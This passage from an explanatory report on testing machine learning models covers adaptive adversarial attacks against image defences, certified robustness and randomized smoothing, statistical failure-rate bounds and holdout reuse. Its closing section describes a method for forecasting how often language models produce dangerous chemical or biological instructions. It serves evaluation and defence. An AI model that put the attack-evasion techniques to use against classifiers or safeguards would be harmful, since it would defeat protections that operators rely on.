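After learning this lesson repeatedly, researchers widely accepted by 2020 that anyone proposing a defence should test it with an adaptive attack, a search designed for that particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) estimates that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by the time it was written.

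"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" re-evaluated 13 defences from leading machine learning conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Most of the defences gave no protection, although almost all of their developers had tested them with adaptive attacks. All the developers acknowledged that the new attacks worked, except those behind one defence, who did not reply.

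One of the defences kept only the largest outputs in each layer of the network and set the others to zero. A tiny change to the image could then make the network's outputs jump, which destroyed the gradient information that the usual search relies on. Adversarial examples still existed, but that search could no longer find them.

The successful attacks needed no new technology and were simpler than the ones the developers had tried. Developers often reused an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to their own defence. Some also chose a loss function that measured an attack's success poorly, so even maximizing it perfectly could have missed a failure.

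Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, which limits the use of adversarial search in a regression suite. The airline can rerun a fixed search after every update, and a new failure would be informative. But if the airline has also changed how the model handles images, a pass may only mean that the old search no longer suits the new model. The researchers chose the 13 defences to illustrate a variety of strategies, so the results do not give a failure rate for defences in general.

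### The current position on images

The best-established defence is adversarial training, which, like RobOT, trains the model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), it still holds up under adaptive attacks. However, it scales poorly to large models, does not carry over to other kinds of attack, and makes models less accurate on ordinary images.

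Public benchmarks measure progress in robustness. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and the standard test allows each colour value to change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. In an old copy of the RobustBench leaderboard, the best entry, from October 2020, had a robust accuracy of 65.87%. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes a tool for robustness testing, used ten models from the same leaderboard, and the strongest reached 70.69%. Even if a better model has appeared since, progress on this test has been slow.

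*VanillaBench* (2026) examines how much accuracy robust models lose on unaltered images. Its CIFAR-10 models were 82% to 94% accurate on unaltered images and 27% to 64% under attack. On ImageNet, where each value could change by only 4 levels, the ranges were 50% to 84% and 26% to 64%. The top CIFAR-10 figure is below the 2020 record, so the comparison evidently leaves out some of the strongest models. *VanillaBench* also compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or similar design, and still found the robust models substantially less accurate on unaltered images.

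### Testing the search itself

When a search finds no failures, the airline needs some way to tell whether the model is robust or the search is weak. Zimmermann and colleagues do this by planting a known weakness and checking whether the search finds it. This resembles mutation testing, but it tests an attack instead of a test suite.

For each test image x, they make a small classifier that is certain to have an adversarial example:

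1. They generate many altered images well inside the permitted set, and one or more exactly on its boundary.
2. They keep all the layers of the original network except the last.
3. They train a new last layer to give one label to x and the inner images, and another label to the boundary images.
4. If the new classifier separates the two groups perfectly, each boundary image is an adversarial example for x. If it does not, they skip that image.
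5. They run the original search on the new classifier and record whether it finds any adversarial example.

Keeping the earlier layers matters because they usually contain whatever obstructs the search. The score is the share of images on which the search succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 0.95. They also try random changes to the images, using about as many model runs as the search. If random changes succeed nearly as often as the search, the planted weakness was too easy to find.

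They applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 defences, some of which were also among the 13 from 2020. Eleven evaluations failed. Later attacks had already broken nine of the 11 defences involved, but nobody had yet broken the other two.

The evaluation of one of these two scored 0.04, so the search missed the planted weakness 96% of the time. A mistake in the code caused this by letting some of the network's internal settings change during the attack. After the researchers corrected the mistake and increased the number of steps from 20 to 75, the score rose to 1.0 and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

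The other defence used a detector to reject suspicious images, and the original search did not account for it. A search can find a planted weakness in such a system by luck if the detector rarely rejects anything. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore added an inverted test, in which the search had to find an adversarial example that the detector rejected. The original search scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. A new search that accounted for the detector scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

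Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the planted weakness was so easy to find that random changes found it more than 75% of the time. In the other, the search worked properly, but its users had set the wrong goal. The search looked for changes that would alter the model's predicted label, even when that label was already wrong, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test could not detect this flaw because the small classifiers it builds always label the original image correctly.

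Conversely, four of the improved attacks broke their defences but still scored below 0.95, which suggests that even stronger attacks exist. A low score is therefore good evidence that a search is weak, but a high score only removes one reason to doubt the search. The airline could still require this check before accepting a supplier's robustness figures, since it takes far less work than designing a new attack.

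### Attacks that nobody trained for

Even a strong search covers only the changes in its permitted set, and a customer trying to deceive the airline need not stay within an L∞ limit. Kang and colleagues studied how networks trained against one attack perform against others. They trained 48 networks on 100 ImageNet categories, each against one of eight attacks at a chosen strength, and tested them on the other attacks as well.

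Their score compares a network with others that trained specifically against the attack in question:

score = 100 × (the network's accuracy, summed over six strengths of the attack) / (the best accuracy from training against that attack, summed over the same strengths).

The table gives results for networks trained against L∞ changes. The last column averages the scores for six other attacks: snow, fog, warping, changes to the compressed JPEG file, patterned noise, and changes with a limited total size.

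| Largest change per pixel value in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Score against L∞ attacks | Average score against six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 levels | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 levels | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 levels | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 levels | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training against one attack gave some protection against the others, since every network trained this way beat the ordinary one. But raising the strength from 8 levels to 16 increased the L∞ score by 6.5 points and lowered the average for the other attacks by 4.7. A team that looked only at the L∞ score would have chosen the network that was worse on average against the other attacks. Training against L2 changes did better on the six other attacks, with a best average of 50.7.

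Test results also depend on the strength of the attack. One network trained against L2 changes seemed to resist slight warping, but stronger warping showed that its protection against L2 changes had not transferred to warping.

These results come from one network design in 2019, and the six attacks are only those that Kang and colleagues thought of. RobOT's retrained models showed a similar weakness on images altered by other tools. The practical remedy is to keep some kinds of attack out of training and use them only for testing. The airline could let its engineers train against changes in pixel values but save warping and artificial shadows for the final evaluation.

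### Proving that no failure exists

Wang and colleagues describe adversarial testing as giving upper bounds on robustness and formal verification as giving lower bounds. For example, if a search finds a failure at a distance of 3 from a photograph, the model is not robust to changes of that size. If a proof also rules out any failure closer than 1, the model is robust to changes smaller than 1, and the smallest harmful change is between 1 and 3.

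Many networks use neurons that output max(0, z), so each neuron is either off and outputs zero, or on and outputs z. For any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the network is a linear formula, and ordinary algebra gives its lowest value. An exact verifier checks every possible pattern.

For example, take a network with a single input x and two neurons:

a = max(0, x − 1), b = max(0, 1 − x), score = 0.5 − a − b.

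It answers "intact" if the score is above zero. The input is 1, and it may change by up to 0.3 in either direction.

- If x is between 1 and 1.3, b is zero and the score is 1.5 − x, which is at least 0.2.
- If x is between 0.7 and 1, a is zero and the score is x − 0.5, which is again at least 0.2.

The score is positive in both cases, so no permitted change alters the answer. This result is a robustness certificate, and it covers infinitely many untested inputs.

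Exact verification is difficult because there are so many cases to check. If 100 neurons can each be on or off, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, patterns. Verifiers rule out many patterns at once, but *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported that no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations. Even networks of that size had to be trained in a way that limited what they could learn.

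Conservative methods save time by calculating a range for each neuron separately. In the example, a and b can each reach 0.3, so such a method can show only that the score is at least 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.1. The network is robust, but the method cannot certify it because it allows for both neurons peaking together, which never happens. A conservative method that cannot certify a model has therefore not found a failure. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) still describe methods with exact guarantees as scaling poorly to large models in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*.

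### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier, g, from the original network, f, without analysing f's internal calculations. To label a photograph, g makes many copies, adds random noise to every pixel value in each, runs f on all of them, and returns the most common label. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

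Cohen and colleagues proved that if f gives the most common label to a noisy copy with a probability of at least p_A, where p_A is above one half, then g returns that label for every image within an L2 distance of

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of that function.

Suppose σ = 0.5 and f labels 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies of a suitcase photograph "intact". The true probability could be a little lower than 99%, so the airline uses a statistical lower bound of 0.989, which has 99.9% confidence. Since Φ⁻¹(0.989) is about 2.29,

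R = 0.5 × 2.29 ≈ 1.15.

No change with an L2 size below 1.15 can alter g's answer. A change of size 1.0 could shift one pixel value by all 255 levels, 100 values by about 25 levels each, or 1,000 values by 8 levels each.

The proof works because a small change to the photograph moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds largely overlap. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier, out of all those consistent with p_A, would lose the most votes when the cloud moves by a distance r. For that worst case, the share of votes for the original label falls to

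Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ).

If r is 1.0 in the example, this is Φ(2.29 − 2) = Φ(0.29), or 61%, so the label keeps its majority. At r = 1.145 the share falls to 50% and the guarantee ends. The argument does not depend on how f works, so it applies to a network of any size that the airline has enough computing power to run many times.

The certificate has a chance of being wrong, 0.1% in this case, because the airline estimates p_A from a sample. It applies to the smoothed classifier g and not to f, so the airline has to use g in service. And g may give the same wrong answer everywhere within the radius, because the calculation would give the same radius if the suitcase were actually damaged.

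### How much smoothing can certify

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that g labels correctly with a certificate of at least r. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues achieved 49% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 19% at 2.0, using the best noise level for each radius. Sun and colleagues report more recent results for a system with 857 million parameters, of which 552 million are in a network that removes noise from each copy and 305 million are in the classifier. Their own method uses another network to set the noise level for each image.

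| Noise level σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every image | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| 1.0 for every image | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Chosen for each image | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

More noise allows larger certificates but makes the images harder to recognise. The first row contains a zero because, with a sample of 10,000 copies, even a unanimous vote can certify a radius of only about 3.2σ, or 1.6 when σ is 0.5. Choosing the noise for each image avoids that cutoff, and Sun and colleagues' method beat an earlier method of the same kind at radii from 0.5 to 1.5. But a fixed level of 0.5 certified more images at every radius up to 1.5, so a team that cares only about small changes has little reason to use the more complicated system.

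Certificates also take time to compute. With 10,000 copies of each small CIFAR-10 image, ordinary smoothing took 14 seconds per image on one graphics processor, and Sun and colleagues' method took 23. The airline could spend that long on a disputed claim, but probably not on every photograph.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports faster certification and much higher certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy falls from 86.1% at a radius of 0.5 to 81.0% at 3.0, while that of the best earlier method in its comparison falls from 69.8% to 29.2%. These radii measure the sum of the changes, so they are not comparable with those in the table above. The method replaces the network near each image with a linear approximation and calculates how noise affects that approximation. Its certificates therefore depend on the approximation being close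 to the real network, which Cohen and colleagues' theorem does not require.

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to a classifier that is built on a language model and looks for attacks on computer networks. Measured robustness under attack was higher than certified accuracy in every comparison, by up to 30 percentage points. A gap in this direction is expected when a certificate is valid, but it does not show that the system is 30 points more robust than the proof guarantees. The attacks targeted a different model and may have been weak against this one, and the measured figure counts only inputs that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack. The method also cannot be applied directly to the airline's messages, because it adds numerical noise to its inputs and the messages are made of words.

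### Whether anyone can prove a property of a neural network

In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) contrasts traditional systems, whose reliability rests on provable properties, with AI systems, which he considers opaque, empirical and unpredictable. A stronger version of this view is that people can refute a claim about a neural network by finding a counterexample, but can never prove such a claim.

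Taken literally, the stronger version is false. The certificate for the two-neuron network is a proof, and exact verifiers produce the same kind of proof for larger networks. Cohen and colleagues' theorem is also proved, but applying it to a particular photograph requires sampling, which leaves a small chance of error. Smoothing also works on opaque networks, because the theorem treats the network as a black box.

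All these proofs concern sets of inputs that we can define mathematically, such as every image within a distance of 1.15 from a given image. The makers of a self-driving car want to know that it will detect any pedestrian, but a verifier cannot check this because nobody has a formula that separates images of pedestrians from all others. A network trained to recognise pedestrians could supply a definition, though the proof would then depend on that network being right.

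Certificates around known photographs cover too little to fill the gap. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values. If all of them change equally, an L2 radius of 1.0 allows each to change by about two thirds of one level out of 255. A passing cloud or a step to the left would change the photograph far more than that, though a driver would still easily see the pedestrian.

Attackers can use the same gap. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, describes a "Shadow Attack" that defeats certified defences. If a certificate is sound, an attack has to make changes that the certificate does not cover. For example, a shadow across a suitcase may change thousands of pixel values by a large amount and still look natural.

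The view is therefore right about "any pedestrian" but wrong about the distance around a particular photograph. The airline could obtain a certificate for each photograph a customer uploads, because calculating one doesn't require the correct label. The certificate would show that no tiny alteration of the file could change the decision, but not that the customer had photographed the right suitcase or that the model was correct to call it damaged.

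## What a pass rate shows about inputs like those tested

A robustness certificate covers every input close to a known one, but most future messages won't be close to any the airline has on file. To put an upper limit on the failure rate for those messages, the airline has to test a random sample and generalize from it. This doesn't guarantee that the model will handle any particular message correctly.

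Suppose the airline has a second, simpler model that only decides whether a message reports a danger, such as smoke in the cabin. Engineers test it on about 3,000 messages, and it gets every one right.

### The zero-failure bound

If the model's true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, it passes one test with probability 1 − p and all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The airline chooses a small number α, usually 0.05, and makes n large enough that

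(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α, which means n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p).

If all n tests pass, the airline can claim with confidence 1 − α that the failure rate is below p. For 95% confidence, n must be roughly 3/p, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence | Failures in a million messages at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 50,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 10,000 |
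| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 100 |
| 0.0001% | about 3 million | 1 |

The 95% describes the method, not this particular model. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% or worse would pass all 2,995 tests at most 5% of the time. Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, similarly defines a sound rule for releasing software as one that limits the probability of accepting an unacceptable system.

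The number of possible messages doesn't appear in the formula, so a random sample of 2,995 messages is as informative about 10²⁸ possible messages as about a million. The low target rate alone creates the need for large samples, although *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) attributes it partly to the enormous number of possible images. Testers can put an upper limit on the failure rate even though, as Dijkstra pointed out, they can try only a negligible fraction of the inputs.

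Even a model with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing 2,995 tests in a row. Wiesbrock gives a formula for choosing the number of tests so that a good system is also likely to pass. To keep the chance of rejecting this model and the chance of accepting one at the 0.1% limit to at most 5% each, the airline needs about 31,500 tests and can allow about 22 failures.

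If one message in 1,000 reports a danger, even a model that always answers "no danger" has a failure rate of 0.1%. To put an upper limit on the share of danger reports that the model misses, the airline needs to test it on 2,995 danger reports.

Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, separate the two kinds of error in this way for software that estimates customers' ages at shop tills. Missing a customer under 18 is a legal problem, while stopping an adult is only a nuisance. Their test sets contain 60, 600 or 1,500 under-age people, for failure rates of 5%, 0.5% and 0.2% respectively. After the test, they set the cutoff just above the highest age the software estimated for any of the under-age people. In a simulation with 1,500 under-age people, that cutoff was 25.1 years, and 77% of adults could buy without a manual check.

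Choosing a single cutoff after the test does not make the result too optimistic, although choosing cutoffs after a test can do so in general. More than a share p of under-age people would get past the cutoff only if all n estimates in the test had fallen below the level that a share p of under-age people's estimates exceed. The probability of that is again (1 − p)ⁿ.

Ivrissimtzis and colleagues also treat the formula as a rule of thumb, because it assumes that every person is equally likely to cause a failure. The formula can still hold when some people are harder to judge than others, since p can be an average over easy and hard cases. But the researchers' test sets contain equal numbers of people of each age from 12 to 17, and the average for that mix may differ from the average at a real till.

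### Systems that answer differently each time

A classifier with fixed weights normally gives the same answer to the same message. A language model may not, because the software around it usually chooses each word at random according to the model's probabilities. Suppose the airline uses one to write replies, and one test checks that the reply gives the correct deadline for a refund. If 50 reruns of that test all pass, the limit on its failure rate is

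1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 0.058,

so the system may still give the wrong deadline up to 5.8% of the time. Getting the limit below 1% takes 299 clean reruns.

The airline learns more from testing new messages than from rerunning old ones. Suppose it runs 60 messages 50 times each and all 3,000 replies are good. If certain messages always cause a bad reply, it has had only 60 chances to find one, and can rule out only failure rates above 4.9%. If it instead runs 3,000 different messages once each, also without a failure, every run tests a new message as well as new random choices by the system, and the limit falls to 0.1%. The airline should therefore use most of its runs for new messages, and rerun only those tests where one wrong reply would be serious.

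Rerunning only the failed tests is worse than not rerunning any, because it inflates the pass rate. Some teams repeat a failed test up to twice and record a pass if any run succeeds. Under this rule, a system that fails a test 40% of the time would pass with probability 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%.

### Matching the mix of inputs

The bound holds only if the tests are drawn from the operational profile, the probability distribution of inputs that the system meets in use. Wiesbrock's classifier for cats and dogs scored 94%, 86% or 90.7% depending only on the mix of pictures. A test with no failures can mislead in the same way. Suppose a classifier never fails on cats but fails on 1% of dogs. In Germany, where there are three dogs for every four cats, its failure rate would be 0.43%. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs has a 37% chance of seeing no failures, and would then claim with 95% confidence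 that the rate is below 0.3%.

Wiesbrock's remedy is to write down the operational profile as a model and draw the test cases from it. He developed the method for trains that drive themselves, and it has five steps:

1. People list the things that can occur in the conditions of use and divide their attributes into classes, much like the airline's factors and levels. Each combination of classes is an abstract test case.
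2. They give each attribute a probability distribution. If three in seven pictures show a dog and a third of dogs are black, the abstract test case "black dog" has a probability of 3/7 × 1/3 = 1/7.
3. They describe how attributes depend on each other, for instance that rain makes pedestrians less likely. An algorithm combines these descriptions with the distributions from step 2 into a probability for every abstract test case.
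4. A program draws abstract test cases at random according to those probabilities, then fills in exact values, such as the length and curvature of each section of track.
5. Testers find, film or simulate a matching input, run the system and apply the statistics.

The third step makes the method practical. The airline's five factors, with four levels each, have 1,024 combinations, and their probabilities are too many to estimate individually. The five separate distributions require only 15 probabilities, plus a few numbers for the dependencies.

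Ignoring a dependency between input features can distort the estimated failure rate. Suppose 10% of messages are sarcastic and 25% come from social media. The model mislabels 30% of sarcastic messages from social media, 10% of sarcastic messages from elsewhere and 2% of the rest. If sarcasm were equally common everywhere, the failure rate would be 3.3%. If 60% of the sarcastic messages come from social media, the failure rate is 4.0%, even though the overall shares of sarcastic and social media messages are the same.

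Wiesbrock cites earlier experiments in which even rough probabilities gave better results than combinatorial selection. A customer can also read the method's assumptions and dispute them before testing begins. But the confidence level doesn't account for the chance that the probabilities are wrong. Because labelled data are expensive, Wiesbrock recommends using the method with simulated inputs. The airline would then also have to show that the system fails as often on simulated inputs as on real ones.

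A test set with the right proportion of each class is still unrepresentative if the examples within each class are unusual. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) point out in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* that the makers of image collections typically fill each class with whatever pictures are easiest to get, such as the first results of a web search. Statisticians call this quota sampling, and it gives reliable estimates only if the choice within each class is close to random. A larger collection made in the same way has the same bias.

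They conclude that held-out sets have little statistical foundation. That seems right for photographs from the web, where nobody has a list of all possible images to draw from. They acknowledge an exception for a hospital that keeps every X-ray it takes for a year. Those images can serve as a random sample if the hospital's X-rays change little from year to year. The airline can also draw a random sample of last month's messages, because every message passes through its own computers, but it has to assume that next month's will be similar.

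### Near-duplicates

The formula multiplies the probabilities of passing, which is valid only if the tests are independent. Suppose the airline's 3,000 messages consist of 300 originals and nine paraphrases of each. The model may well treat all ten versions alike, so ten passes may be little more informative than one.

The loss depends on how failures cluster within families. Let s be the average share of a family of ten that fails when at least one member does. If the overall failure rate is p, a family contains a failure with probability p/s, so the probability that all 300 families pass is (1 − p/s)³⁰⁰. Passing the whole suite is therefore about as strong evidence as passing 300/s independent tests.

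| When a family contains a failure | Effective number of tests | Limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All ten versions fail | 300 | 1.0% |
| Half of them fail | 600 | 0.5% |
| Only one fails | 3,000 | 0.1% |

When no test fails, s cannot be estimated from the results, so the cautious choice is to count each family once. The same applies to sentences generated from a single template.

Real messages can also be near-duplicates. If the airline takes all its test messages from one day, and 400 of them concern the same cancelled flight, it learns little about other cancellations. Drawing the same number of messages from a whole year largely solves this.

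*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) reports a belief among researchers that dependence between successive inputs has a negligible effect when failures are rare, and calls for further study. But the effect is not negligible for a suite full of paraphrases, because it could make the limit ten times higher.

### Tuning against the same suite

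The bound also holds only if nobody chose the model based on its results on the same tests. Suppose the engineers build 20 models, each with a true failure rate of exactly 0.1%, and run all of them on the same 2,995 messages. Each has a 5% chance of passing. If the models fail independently of one another, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The airline would probably release a model that doesn't meet the limit, while believing with 95% confidence that it does.

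If the engineers choose all 20 models before seeing any results, the airline can correct for the multiple tests by dividing α by 20, which raises the number of messages needed from 2,995 to 5,989. But engineers normally look at one result before building the next model, which can distort the results more.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how much with data that contain no pattern at all. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random numbers and a label chosen by the equivalent of a coin toss. No classifier can do better than 50% on such data. An imaginary analyst then did something that looks careful:

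1. The analyst found the numbers that seemed to be correlated with the label in the training data.
2. The analyst kept only those with a similar correlation in the held-out set.
3. The analyst combined the 500 strongest into a classifier and measured its accuracy on the held-out set.

The classifier scored over 63% on the held-out data, while its accuracy on new data remained at 50%. The second step caused the error because it selected numbers that happened to match the held-out labels. Each check revealed little about those labels, but the classifier combined hundreds of small coincidences.

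#### Counting what the engineers could have learned

Continuous integration is the practice of testing software automatically after every change. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that limits the damage from reusing a test set by telling engineers only whether each new model passed. After H tests, there are 2ᴴ possible sequences of passes and failures, so the engineers could have built at most about 2ᴴ different models in response. Dividing α by 2ᴴ accounts for all of them.

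Because α is inside a logarithm, the required sample grows only in proportion to H. For the airline's 20 models, it is about 16,850 messages. If testing ends with the first pass, every earlier result was a failure, so there is only one possible history and 5,989 messages are enough.

Renggli and colleagues mostly consider how to measure accuracy to within one percentage point with 99.99% reliability. This takes about 46,000 labels for one model, 63,000 for 32 models if the engineers see no results, and 157,000 if they see a pass or fail each time. Collecting a new test set for each of the 32 models would take about two million labels. With a tolerance of five points, 6,279 labels are enough for all 32 models, even if the engineers see each result. For some common tests, Renggli and colleagues reduce the number of labels by up to a factor of 100.

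They consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels a month reasonable, because two to four engineers could produce that many in a day at two seconds per label. Reading a complaint takes longer than two seconds, though that may be enough time to recognise a cat.

The system counts how often the engineers have used a test set. When they reach the agreed number, it prompts for a new set and releases the old one to them as validation data. It can also send the results to someone outside the development team, which keeps the smaller correction valid. None of these corrections applies once engineers have read the messages the model got wrong, because those contain far more information than a pass or fail result.

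#### A held-out set that adds noise

Dwork and colleagues propose a more flexible method called Thresholdout. Engineers can ask for the accuracy of any model, but a program answers for them:

1. It measures accuracy on both the training data and the held-out set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds a little random noise, it returns the training accuracy. The engineers learn only that the model has not overfitted.
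3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out accuracy with some noise and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout gave a valid estimate of the accuracy instead of the false 63%. The number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as few of them involve overfitting. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) identifies this condition as a limitation, because the number of bad hypotheses the method can handle grows only with the square of the set's size.

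A large network may memorise its training data, so almost every question could use up some of the budget. The airline can avoid this by comparing the held-out set with separate validation data, which the theory allows. The threshold is a harder problem to avoid. The experiment used four percentage points, which is useful when accuracy is near 60% but far too coarse to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.01%. To support a claim about rare failures, the airline needs a new test set that nobody has used for tuning.

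### Very low failure rates

Some systems must fail much less often than any of the airline's. Goldman and Tsotsos list official limits. The strictest of four international safety levels allows one failure in 10,000 uses for a part that rarely operates, and one in 100 million hours for a part that operates continuously. For each key component of an aircraft, the limit is one failure in a billion flight hours.

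A tester can show the first of these with 29,956 tests and no failures. Showing the last takes about three billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years. With 1,000 aircraft flying day and night, it would still take 342 years.

Faster computers don't remove the need for correct labels. To show that a classifier fails on fewer than one image in 100 million, testers need about 300 million labelled images. One person labelling an image every two seconds, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need 83 years. The labels would also have to be extremely accurate. If people mislabel one image in 10,000, the test set contains 30,000 wrong labels, and a perfect classifier would seem to fail on all of them.

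The system and its surroundings also have to stay the same throughout the test. If engineers retrain the model after the first year, the earlier results apply to a different model, and testing has to start again.

One way around this is to use two systems, so that an accident requires both to fail, but the benefit depends on how often they fail together. If each fails once in 10,000 uses and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 100 million. But fog that hides a pedestrian from one camera system probably hides the pedestrian from the other. If the second system fails in 1% of the cases where the first does, the joint rate is one in a million, 100 times higher. Zhao, Banks and colleagues describe how to divide a reliability target between two such systems as an open problem. Showing by testing alone that the two almost never fail together takes as many tests as showing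 an equally low failure rate for a single system.

### Adding evidence from before the test

Bayesian methods take into account what the airline already knew, which the zero-failure bound leaves out. The tester starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes which failure rates seem plausible before testing. After n tests with no failures, the tester reweights each failure rate p in proportion to (1 − p)ⁿ, the probability of that result if p were the true rate.

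The difficulty is choosing the prior. People who don't want to commit themselves often use a standard one, such as the uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally plausible, or the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1. Zhao and colleagues warn that both add unjustified assumptions and can make estimates dangerously optimistic when there are few or no failures. With the Jeffreys prior, for example, a tester can claim 95% confidence in a failure rate below 0.1% after about 1,920 clean tests instead of 2,995, without knowing anything more about the system.

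They recommend conservative Bayesian inference, in which the tester states only what the evidence supports, such as a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some low value ε. The method then finds, among the priors consistent with this statement, the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

For the airline, let ε be 0.01% and the required limit p be 0.1%. The least favourable prior puts all of θ at exactly ε, where a clean result is least likely among the low rates. It puts the rest just above p, where a clean result is most likely among the unacceptable rates. After n clean tests, the confidence that the failure rate is within the limit is

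θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 0.01% | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence in the 0.1% limit |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 70% | 2,329 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

An airline with a prior confidence of 50% needs more tests than the ordinary bound requires, but one with a prior confidence of 95% needs none, because it has already assumed what it wanted to show. The method is useful mainly when the prior confidence is between 50% and 95%, and only if the airline can justify that figure.

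Prior confidence in a system doesn't make it practical to verify extremely low failure rates by testing. A tester who is already 90% sure that a system fails at most once in a billion uses still needs about 83 million failure-free tests, about 28% of the usual number, to be 95% sure that it fails at most once in 100 million.

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on how engineers built the system, including formal proofs of robustness. For ordinary software, a proof can justify some confidence that the failure rate is exactly zero. This is harder to argue for a learned model, because even the best possible classifier makes some errors if people disagree about the correct labels. The method also requires independent tests and a constant operational profile, and Zhao and colleagues list both as open challenges.

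*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* describes one way to turn robustness results into a failure rate. Zhao and colleagues divide the input space into small cells, estimate how often the model fails in each, and weight the results by how often inputs fall in that cell. In their example, each input is two numbers, and splitting each number's range into 250 intervals gives 62,500 cells. If a cell contains no labelled example, they take the model's majority answer there as correct, so the method misses an error that fills the whole cell. With ten numbers per input, the same grid would have about 10²⁴ cells, and a photograph has many thousands of numbers. Zhao and colleagues present the method as preliminary and identify its poor scaling as a difficulty.

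### Forecasting rare behaviour

Another reply is that a pass contains more information than the zero-failure bound uses. If a language model refuses 100 requests for dangerous instructions, it may have been almost certain to refuse all of them, or it may have come close to answering several. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this difference to predict behaviour that did not occur in the test. Most of them work at Anthropic, and they tested Anthropic's own models.

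They define a request's elicitation probability as the probability that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They estimate this by sampling many answers, or by calculating the probability that the model gives one particular harmful answer. The forecast then has three steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probabilities of several hundred requests and keep the ten highest.
2. Convert each probability q to a score, −ln(−ln q), and fit a straight line between the scores and the logarithm of how rare such requests are.
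3. Extend the line to rarer requests.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. Along this line, −ln q falls by a constant factor each time requests become ten times rarer. Suppose the worst request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves with each tenfold step, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the worst request in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the worst in 100,000. The forecast reveals this risk even though a test of 1,000 requests would almost certainly have shown no failures.

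Jones and colleagues tried this with requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low, and so falsely reassuring, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

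The average error was less impressive, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of several thousand on average. Many of those errors concerned probabilities too small to matter much in practice.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku counted any answer that contained a telltale word, which is closer to what a developer wants to know. In that experiment, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

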